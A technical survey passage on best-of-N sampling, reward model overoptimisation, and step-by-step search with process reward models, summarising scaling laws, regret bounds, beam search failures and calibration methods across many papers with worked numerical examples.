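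The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d grows roughly with the square root of log N, the score falls slowly as N increases. If the peak comes at N = 100, the score would return to its starting level at about 5 million samples, far outside the range that anyone tested. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000 samples.

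Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and both constants changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This suggests that a stronger generator does not exploit the reward model's errors any faster, though only two sizes were compared.

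Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, where search reaches outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation from their own theory. Open reward models look light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors would not produce a fall, so they think the errors in the experiment depended on quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

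The gold model is itself a learned reward model from the same family as its proxies, so its errors may be correlated with theirs in ways that a person's would not be. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A system that could do so might not follow the same curve.

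### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Many papers used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N is, best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

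The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice in a batch. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For example, if no exact wording of a long letter has a probability above one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 at N = 1,000. The formula can be badly wrong for a one-word answer.

The correction barely affects the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because their formula turns each N into a fixed value of d. The fitted curve therefore describes gold score against N equally well whatever the true KL divergence is. The correction matters more when researchers compare best-of-N with another method at equal KL divergence, because the formula can overstate best-of-N's divergence. Gao and colleagues advise against such comparisons for a different reason: reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for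 a similar gain.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that a system is safe from reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if errors have the 1/x³ tail used earlier, a policy could copy the generator except once in 10,000 draws, when it returns an output that the reward model overrates by more than a million. Its average score would rise by about 100 or more, while true quality would hardly change. Its KL divergence would be about 0.003, compared with the 0.19 that the formula gives for best-of-2.

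Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N's win rate against a fresh draw from the generator soon levels off. Judged by the reward model's own scores, this rate is at most N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The limit is 90% for nine samples and 99% for 99, so searching beyond 99 samples can raise it by less than one percentage point, although the search keeps finding rarer outputs.

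### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. No method whose KL divergence stays within K can then gain more than

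σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of 2pM draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average.

Extra data raises the limit slowly because of the logarithm. With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.001, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.2. The result also suggests keeping K no higher than roughly log(pM), because a much higher K adds nothing to the possible gain and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N with long outputs, K is about log N − 1, so N can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

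Their experiments repeated the design by Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The proposed law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score and fitted better than rules in which the gain grows linearly or as the square root of M. Under this law, the gain levels off instead of falling. The proof that a search can come close to the limit uses a well-chosen set of comparisons and a generator that suits them, so it doesn't rule out a fall in true quality with an ordinary reward model.

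### What a small average error guarantees

A developer often knows only how accurate a reward model is on typical outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true quality a search can guarantee given only that information. They measure accuracy by ε², the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's outputs. They define regret as how far the search's average true reward falls below that of a better policy the search would ideally match.

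The answer also depends on coverage, C. To compute C, divide the better policy's probability of producing an output by the generator's, and average this ratio over the better policy's outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues limit the same average for the search to β. A larger C means worse coverage. If the better policy returns only the best tenth of the generator's outputs, in their original proportions, C is 10.

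Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C·ε²), however many samples it draws. For any algorithm, some combination of true rewards and reward model, with the stated average error, causes at least this much regret. Intuitively, a reward model can have a low average error even when its errors are concentrated on the outputs that the better policy favours.

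For best-of-N they prove an upper bound. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at most of order

C/N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as the better policy's outputs, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the loss from overoptimisation. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the generator, so the reward model's mean squared error over the selected outputs can be as high as N·ε², which is a root-mean-square error of ε√N.

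With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression gives these values:

| N | C/N | ε√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These numbers are bounds rather than predictions, and the dropped constants could change all of them. The theorem requires N to be somewhat larger than C, so the row for N = 10 is only an illustration. A regret bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because regret here ranges from 0 to 1.

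The expected loss with a particular reward model can be much smaller than the table's limit. For example, a reward model might be exact except on one output in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. Its ε is 0.01. A batch of 159 has a 1.6% chance of containing such an output, so the expected loss is at most 0.016, compared with the table's limit of 0.13. At 10,000 samples, the chance rises to 63%. For the loss to come near the limit at N = 159, the errors would have to be smaller and more common, such as an overestimate of 0.13 on one output in 159.

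Huang and colleagues prove that worst-case regret grows with N. For every sufficiently large N, some generator and reward model with the given ε produce a regret of order ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with good coverage. This generator and reward model may differ for each N, so the theorem doesn't mean that every imperfect reward model follows the right-hand side of the table.

Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed regret of best-of-N is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), which is 0.1 in the example, while the limit for any algorithm is of order √(C·ε²), or 0.03. A reward model with a tenth of the error would lower that limit tenfold but the best-of-N guarantee less than fivefold. Best-of-N falls short because N has to be both large enough to find good outputs and small enough to avoid the reward model's worst mistakes. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates these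 two requirements and reaches the limit.

Best-of-N comes close to the limit under a stricter condition, that the better policy is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the generator to produce any given output. That number can be exponentially larger than C, because a single output with a very large ratio is enough to raise it. In an experiment on GSM8K with the open reward model OASST, best-of-N accuracy rose with N and then fell while the reward model's scores stayed high.

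### Win rate leads to a different verdict

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) consider outputs that people can only compare in pairs. They judge a search by its win rate, the probability that its output is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting half. The reward model's pairwise error, e, is how often it ranks two random outputs in the wrong order.

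Their bound for best-of-N again has two parts. The first, due to overoptimisation, is of order N·e·log(1/e). The second is the share of the better policy's probability that lies above M times the generator's, where M = N/log(1/e). It is zero if no output is more than M times as likely under the better policy as under the generator. Sriraman and Block also prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no algorithm can guarantee less regret than best-of-N with the right N.

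The two papers don't contradict each other, because one measures loss in expected reward and the other in win rate. For example, a generator might produce outputs with a quality between 0.1 and 0.2, except for one in 100 with a quality of 1. A search that returns the best ordinary output instead of the excellent one loses at least 0.8 in expected reward, but its win rate against a fresh draw falls only from 99.5% to 99%. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds rest on cases like this, in which the reward functions differ on a small set of unlikely outputs with a large effect on expected reward.

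The two papers also measure error differently. Doubling every score changes neither the output that best-of-N picks nor the pairwise error, but it can turn a small squared error into a large one. A low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward, however, because the reward model can still badly misjudge a few rare outputs. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures of success are equivalent apart from scale, and both papers find best-of-N optimal once N is tuned.

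Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural goal and that the case against best-of-N may be overstated. Their argument is persuasive for choosing between chat responses, where preferences are the only evidence. It is less persuasive when some failures are much worse than others, because win rate counts a loss the same whether the answer was clumsy or dangerous.

Their result also depends on choosing N well. The loss from overoptimisation still grows with N, and in the bound it grows in proportion to N rather than to its square root. Their variant of best-of-N removes this growth, but it also has a setting that needs tuning.

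### When an imperfect judge makes the best number of samples finite

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) calculates the best number of samples in a model simple enough to solve. The generator is a regression that guesses a number, and its guesses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its own target, which may differ from the truth.

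In this model, best-of-N with unlimited samples returns the judge's target. Suppose the truth is 10, the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's target is 13. A single guess has an average squared error of 1, while unlimited search has a squared error of 9. If the target were 10.5, the squared error of unlimited search would be 0.25. Unlimited search therefore beats a single guess only if the judge's target is closer to the truth than the guesses typically are.

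Halder and Pehlevan also study a softer selection rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores, and at T = 0 it becomes best-of-N. Let a be the generator's average guess minus the truth, and b the average guess minus the judge's target. Define

C₁ = s² + 2ab and C₂ = C₁ + b².

If both are positive and T is much larger than s², the best number of samples is finite when T is below T* = 6s²·C₂/C₁. It is then roughly

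(4/3) · T* / (T* − T).

Above T*, more samples always help. A judge further from the generator's average guess has a larger b, which usually raises T* and so widens the range of temperatures at which more samples can lower true quality.

In the example with a target of 13, a is 0, b is −3 and T* is 60. At T = 40, the best number of samples is four, but drawing more barely increases the average squared error, which is 0.972 with four samples and 0.973 with unlimited samples. The large increases come at low temperatures, where the formula no longer applies and selection follows the judge closely.

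When the generator's guesses are too low on average, soft selection can give better results with a judge whose target is somewhat too high than with one whose target is the truth, because it moves the output only part of the way towards the target. With best-of-N and a judge whose target is the truth, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N² when N is large.

Halder and Pehlevan compared these results with the behavior of language models on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored them with a simple prompt. The error reached its minimum at a finite number of samples and then rose. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much more accurate process reward model, the error of best-of-N fell almost steadily as N grew. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement as qualitative because nobody can determine values such as b for a language model, so developers can't yet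 use the formula to decide when to stop sampling.

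## Scoring unfinished solutions: where step-by-step search gains and where it breaks

Best-of-N finishes every candidate, even one that goes wrong at the second step. Beam search can drop that candidate early and use the saved computation on others.

Step-by-step search can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a generator gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A single solution is right 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of the time, and an oracle choosing among four finished solutions finds a correct one only 11% of the time. Suppose instead that the generator writes four versions of each step, and an oracle picks a correct version whenever one exists. All four versions of a step are wrong 0.8% of the time, so the search gets all ten steps right 92% of the time. It writes 40 steps, the same number as four full solutions. A learned reward model, unlike the oracle,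 can make a mistake at each of the ten choices, and the search can't easily undo it.

### Expand, score, prune, repeat

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe a common version of beam search. With a budget of 16 candidates and four continuations for each survivor, it runs as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The process reward model scores all 16.
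3. The search keeps the four with the highest scores and deletes the other 12.
4. The generator writes four different next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.

The search repeats the last three steps until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. It then picks the final answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The solutions are not independent attempts, because after a few rounds all 16 may share the same first step.

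### What a step score estimates

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct or how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from there. These can differ. In the problem about Beth's cookies, "16 is four times four" is correct but doesn't help reach the answer, while "80 cookies" is wrong but might still be corrected by a generator that checks its own work. Search needs the chance of finishing correctly, because it has to decide which partial solutions to continue. That chance depends on the generator, but the reward model's input usually doesn't identify which generator is being used.

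Developers often label a step by sampling completions from it. The hard label marks the step correct if any completion succeeds, while the soft label is the share that succeed (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). Suppose the generator finishes correctly from a sound step 20% of the time and reaches the right answer by luck from a flawed step 5% of the time. With eight completions, the hard label marks the sound step wrong 17% of the time and the flawed step correct 34% of the time. With 32 completions, it almost never marks the sound step wrong, but it marks the flawed step correct 81% of the time. The soft label avoids this problem, but with eight completions its standard error for the sound step is 14 percentage points, against a true value of 20%. *SCAN* (2025) also describes the noise in labels made from sampled completions as considerable.

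Human step labels don't necessarily work better than labels derived from sampled completions. Snell and colleagues trained a reward model on a public set of human labels, but it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected distribution shift, because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and their own generator came from Google's PaLM 2 family. They instead labelled steps using completions sampled from their own generator.

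### Pruning errors compound

If each round of search has an independent 5% chance of discarding every correct partial solution, the chance that at least one survives ten rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over 30 rounds, it falls to 21%. For a 95% chance of survival over ten rounds, the chance of discarding them all must be no more than about 0.5% per round.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of the problems have a 10% risk per round and the other half have none, the average risk is still 5%, but a correct solution survives ten rounds 67% of the time. All the losses then occur on problems that the reward model scores inaccurately.

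Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a single round with one correct candidate among n. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and each score has independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, so does the highest score among the wrong candidates. It catches up with the correct candidate's average score at about

n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

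n̂ is about 3 candidates when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scores allows a much larger pool. The model used by Dalal and colleagues doesn't establish that search lowers performance beyond n̂, as they expect. With one correct candidate among n, a random choice is right with probability 1/n, and picking the highest-scoring candidate does better than that even when the scores are noisy.

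In their beam search experiments on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, the effect of keeping more partial solutions depended on the scorer. The search kept up to four partial solutions and generated as many continuations of each. When candidates were scored by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the generator, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.4 percentage points and Mistral-7B lost 3.9 from keeping four instead of one, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. With a process reward model, Llama gained 6.2 points, Mistral 8.9 and Qwen 3.4. Wider beams needed too much compute to run, so the experiments don't show at what width the reward model would stop helping.

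Pruning can discard the better option even when every score is exact. Suppose partial solution A leads to the right answer 60% of the time whatever the next step is. From partial solution B, half of the possible next steps guarantee the right answer and the other half rule it out, so its score is 50%. A search that keeps only one will keep A, but keeping B and trying four next steps would have succeeded 94% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also finds that beam search can fail with exact scores.

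### Small budgets and hard problems

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 candidates. At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell below best-of-N. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, while others had only one or two steps.

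Another method, lookahead search, has the generator continue each candidate by up to three more steps before the reward model scores it. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes up to four times as much compute per candidate. With equal compute, it generally did worse than the other methods.

Snell and colleagues found that the results depended on difficulty, which they measured by how often the generator solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, a sign of overoptimisation. On the next two-fifths, it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. They explain that the reward model is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining errors, whereas on harder problems the generator seldom finds a correct solution without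 guidance. By choosing the method and its settings according to difficulty, they nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. This doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty.

### Falling behind unguided sampling

The generators in this comparison are now old, and so are those in the most detailed study of why beam search loses its lead. That study, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. It compared the pass@N of beam search and independent sampling when both produced the same number of finished solutions, from 1 to 32.

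The experiments tested two scorers. An outcome value model learns from final answers alone to estimate the chance of finishing correctly. A process reward model, trained for these experiments on public labels derived from sampled completions, estimates whether each step is correct. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led independent sampling by over 20 percentage points with one finished solution, but it was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

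The table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points of pass@N. Level 5 problems are the hardest in MATH. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left them out of the training data.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
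| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search lost even though it used much more computation, writing eight candidates per round for every solution it kept. To find the cause, Yu and colleagues looked at runs that used the outcome value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several sampled completions reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and dataset, the search had valid partial solutions at some round and deleted them all. The true share may be lower, because completions that reach the right answer by luck inflate the number of valid partial solutions.

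These results seem to contradict Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps most on fairly hard problems, but the two studies choose the final answer differently. Yu and colleagues use pass@32, which assumes that an oracle picks it. Independent sampling has a large advantage on that measure because its 32 solutions are more varied. Much of that variety doesn't help when a reward model has to pick one answer, as in Snell and colleagues' experiments. Yu and colleagues' result therefore applies most directly where something like a proof checker makes the final choice.

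Later comparisons of step-by-step search with best-of-N have mixed results. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its matching process reward model used more compute than best-of-N without beating it, and that the reward model's scores became less reliable at later steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports results for beam search and best-of-N on MATH500, with 64 candidates and a single process reward model. Beam search was 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate for four ordinary Llama and Qwen generators. For two generators trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, best-of-N was more accurate, at 82% against 70% and 86% against 83%. A plausible reason is that long reasoning requires more rounds of pruning and looks less like the reward model's training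 data, but these figures can't confirm it.

Training the scorer better can help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a method that combines step labels with final answers beat an outcome value model by 4.9% on MATH500, with a Qwen3 generator and 12 continuations per surviving partial solution. A process reward model trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than either.

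### Resampling instead of pruning

Yu and colleagues also tried choosing which candidates to keep partly at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. This made the search 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a valid partial solution when it had one. On MATH, the gain was largest at the highest temperature, where the choice was close to random. Keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates was therefore often worse than picking eight with little regard to score.

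Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, is a more principled form of this idea. The search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, and the generator extends each by one step. Each partial solution is then weighted by its new score divided by its score before that step. The search samples the same number of partial solutions with replacement, in proportion to these weights, so some are copied and others are dropped. Dividing by the old score avoids counting it twice, since a partial solution with a high score already received extra copies in the previous round.

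Suppose four partial solutions had equal scores a round ago and now score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each resampling draw picks them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If only the one scoring 0.4 is correct, a beam search that keeps the top two always discards it, while four random draws keep at least one copy 59% of the time. If instead the one scoring 0.8 is correct, beam search always keeps it, while resampling loses it 13% of the time. Resampling therefore helps when the ranking is unreliable and can hurt when it is good.

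*Rollout Roulette* (2025) applies the method with process reward models and emphasises the variety it preserves. But if one partial solution scores 0.9 and the other three score 0.01, each draw picks the first 97% of the time, and the variety is usually gone after one round. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that overconfident early scores cause this loss. Its fix, deliberately maintaining variety, improved on ordinary particle filtering at every number of partial solutions tested.

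### How small the error must be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (ICML, 2026) prove when approximate step scores are good enough. The goal of the search is to sample from a target distribution, in which each complete solution's probability is proportional to its probability under the generator times its final score.

With ideal scores, a partial solution's score equals the average score after the generator adds one more step. The Bellman error ε is the largest relative deviation from this rule across all partial solutions. For example, if a partial solution scores 0.40 and the average after the next step is 0.44, ε is at least 10%.

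Let H be the number of steps and L the largest factor by which one step can change the score. If nothing limits ε, any algorithm needs computation of at least order L^(2H/3) in the worst case to get reasonably close to the target. With a limit on ε, this lower bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2H/3), which still grows exponentially with H if ε stays fixed. For sequential Monte Carlo, it is enough to carry

L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ)

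partial solutions, where δ is the allowed distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the power of 1 + ε stays below a constant, and the total cost grows only as a polynomial in H. Longer solutions therefore need more accurate step scores.

These guarantees require far more partial solutions than practical budgets allow. With 30 steps, L = 2, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1/30, the formula gives 2.9 million partial solutions. With ε = 0.1, it gives about 150 billion. These numbers are sufficient, but a typical problem may need fewer. The formula also depends on the worst score for any partial solution, including those the generator would hardly ever produce. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves a guarantee for the same method under weaker conditions.

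A simpler method builds a single solution, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the new score. Zhu and Lu prove that the distance between its output distribution and the target is at most 2Hε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H), which is 5% for ten steps and 1.7% for 30.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors add up in this method. A generator picks each letter of a string from a, b and c with equal probability, and the target allows any string without c. The scores are exact, except that they are too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. With ε = 10%, the search writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the output can be told apart from the target almost perfectly. Every string is still free of c, so the errors only change how often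 each valid string appears.

Their remedy is an algorithm that can delete its latest step as well as add one, with probabilities based on the scores and the generator, so it can undo a step that scored too high. They prove that for a broad class of scoring errors, its accuracy doesn't degrade as solutions get longer. Zhu and Lu get a similar guarantee by repeatedly generating complete solutions and accepting each one as a replacement for the current solution with a probability that corrects the accumulated error.

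None of these methods corrects errors in the final score, which defines the target distribution. If the final score is a verifier's decision to accept or reject, even an exact sample from the target is no more likely to be correct than one from rejection sampling with that verifier. Better step scores can reduce the computation the search needs, but they can't raise this limit on accuracy.

### Overconfident scores

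Researchers can't check every partial solution for Bellman error, but they can compare step scores with how often the generator finishes correctly. Park and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, by sampling completions from partial solutions. They grouped predictions by score and averaged the gap between each group's mean score and its success rate. Most of the errors were overestimates of the success rate.

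They then retrained only the model's final layer, using completions for 500 training problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the chance of success instead of one score. One such quantile is a low estimate that the true chance should exceed in 90% of cases. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, using the median prediction after recalibration. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and R1-Qwen-7B is one of the two generators trained to imitate R1.

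| Generator and problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 28 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 24 | 0.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 51 | 7 |

The 0.4 is less impressive than it looks because Llama-3.2-1B solves less than 1% of the AIME problems, so always predicting a near-zero chance of success would do about as well. Simpler corrections that rescale all scores in the same way often failed on AIME.

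Recalibration matters when the score decides how many samples to draw, but it isn't necessary for ranking candidates. If each draw succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) draws, rounded up, which is 7 for p = 50% and 44 for p = 10%.

Park and colleagues used this rule with a limit of 64 draws. With the original scores, the search nearly always stopped after one draw, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 23% on MATH500, compared with 48% when it used all 64 draws. With the recalibrated low estimate, Llama-3.2-1B scored 46% using 64% of the draws. The other five generators used 23% to 36% of the draws and lost between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. On AIME, the rule saved at most 9% of the draws.

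In beam search, the number of continuations written for each surviving partial solution depended on its recalibrated score. For the two generators that imitate R1, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70% to 85% for one and from 83% to 87% for the other, with less than 40% of the usual computation. For the other four generators, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less.

Later methods have reduced the calibration error further. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) improves on quantile regression where the reward model already ranks partial solutions reliably. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses an ensemble of reward models and a second network trained on held-out data, and reports more accurate step scores than quantile regression on every benchmark tested.

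## Choosing how far to search and how to select when scores are unreliable

Setting up a search requires choosing a reward model, a number of samples N and a rule for selecting among them, usually without knowing where the reward model makes its worst mistakes. Many reward model benchmarks measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the better of two outputs the higher score. Pairwise accuracy depends almost entirely on typical outputs, but a long search returns the rare ones with the highest scores.

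In an earlier example, one output in 1,000 was flawed but scored above everything else, which reduced the accuracy of best-of-1,000 to 37%. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an output, so this scoring error lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What benchmark scores predict

Some benchmarks still predict search results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average benchmark scores and their average best-of-N results on other tasks, so the scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in those results. The benchmark's questions on factual accuracy had the highest correlation, and its maths questions were especially good predictors of results in maths and coding. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. *RM-Bench*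 (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark brought larger best-of-N gains in maths and code, though it tested only one generator.

Benchmark scores seem to predict best-of-N results much less well where quality depends on the individual user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a Spearman rank correlation of only 0.26 between its benchmark scores and best-of-N results, and 0.09 for each of two similar benchmarks. Its benchmark did better on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, scoring 0.92 against 0.66 and 0.70 for the other two. The reported rank correlations are all odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With six models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

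A high benchmark score is a reason to choose one reward model over another, but a developer can't tell from the score at what N that reward model will start to pick worse outputs.

### Tuning N on labelled prompts

The most direct way to choose N is to try several values on a small set of prompts for which true quality is known. This doesn't require a separate search for each value. For each prompt, the developer draws m outputs, scores them with the reward model, labels their true quality and sorts them from the lowest score to the highest. If q_i is the true quality of the i-th output in this order, best-of-N has an average true quality of

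Σ q_i · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N), summed from i = N to m.

The fraction is the chance that output i scores highest among N outputs picked at random from the m. Huang and colleagues approximated the same average by repeatedly resampling from about 20,000 outputs per prompt.

The pool of m outputs must be much larger than N. With m = 1,000 and N = 100, the ten highest-scoring outputs carry about 65% of the weight, so a few unusual outputs can change the estimate a lot. With N = 1,000, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single output. Accuracy at small N can't be extrapolated to large N, so testing only small values of N doesn't avoid the problem.

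The best N also depends on the generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared several reward models on two generators. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains levelled off at a small N for every reward model, while with the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B they continued as N grew. A weak generator often produces no correct solution in a small batch, so the reward model has none to select. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to tune N again.

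Tuning requires m labelled outputs per prompt, and afterwards the search takes no more compute than ordinary best-of-N. Tuning can't detect a flaw too rare to appear in the labelled pool, or one that occurs only on other kinds of prompt. It also gives one N for all prompts, although Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the N at which overoptimisation starts for an individual prompt.

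### Finding the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive a condition for the N at which true quality peaks. They replace each score by its percentile u among the generator's outputs, from 0 to 1. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u. Best-of-N returns an output at percentile u with density N·u^(N − 1), so its average true quality is

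∫₀¹ q(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du.

Suppose q(u) = u − u^100, so that true quality follows the score closely up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The expected true quality of the highest-scoring of N draws is then N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100). This is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 for N = 10, and falls to 0.49 for N = 100 and 0.09 for N = 1,000.

At the peak, a small change in N makes no difference, so the derivative of the integral is zero:

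∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N − 1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. It needs pairs of reward model scores and true scores for a set of outputs, but not the generator's probabilities.

True quality can have more than one turning point as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it has at most one, whatever q(u) looks like. Suppose outputs are good between the 50th and 90th score percentiles and above the 99.9th, and bad everywhere else. Best-of-N then returns a good output 61% of the time with three samples, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000. True quality has at most one peak if q(u) rises once and then falls. A developer who doesn't know the shape of q(u) should calculate the whole curve of true quality against N instead of stopping at the first solution.

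### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring output, so lowering N is the only way to make it optimize the score less strongly. Soft best-of-N, which Halder and Pehlevan studied for their regression model, picks one of the N outputs at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T). For four outputs with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, it returns the top output 83% of the time at T = 0.2 and 51% at T = 0.5.

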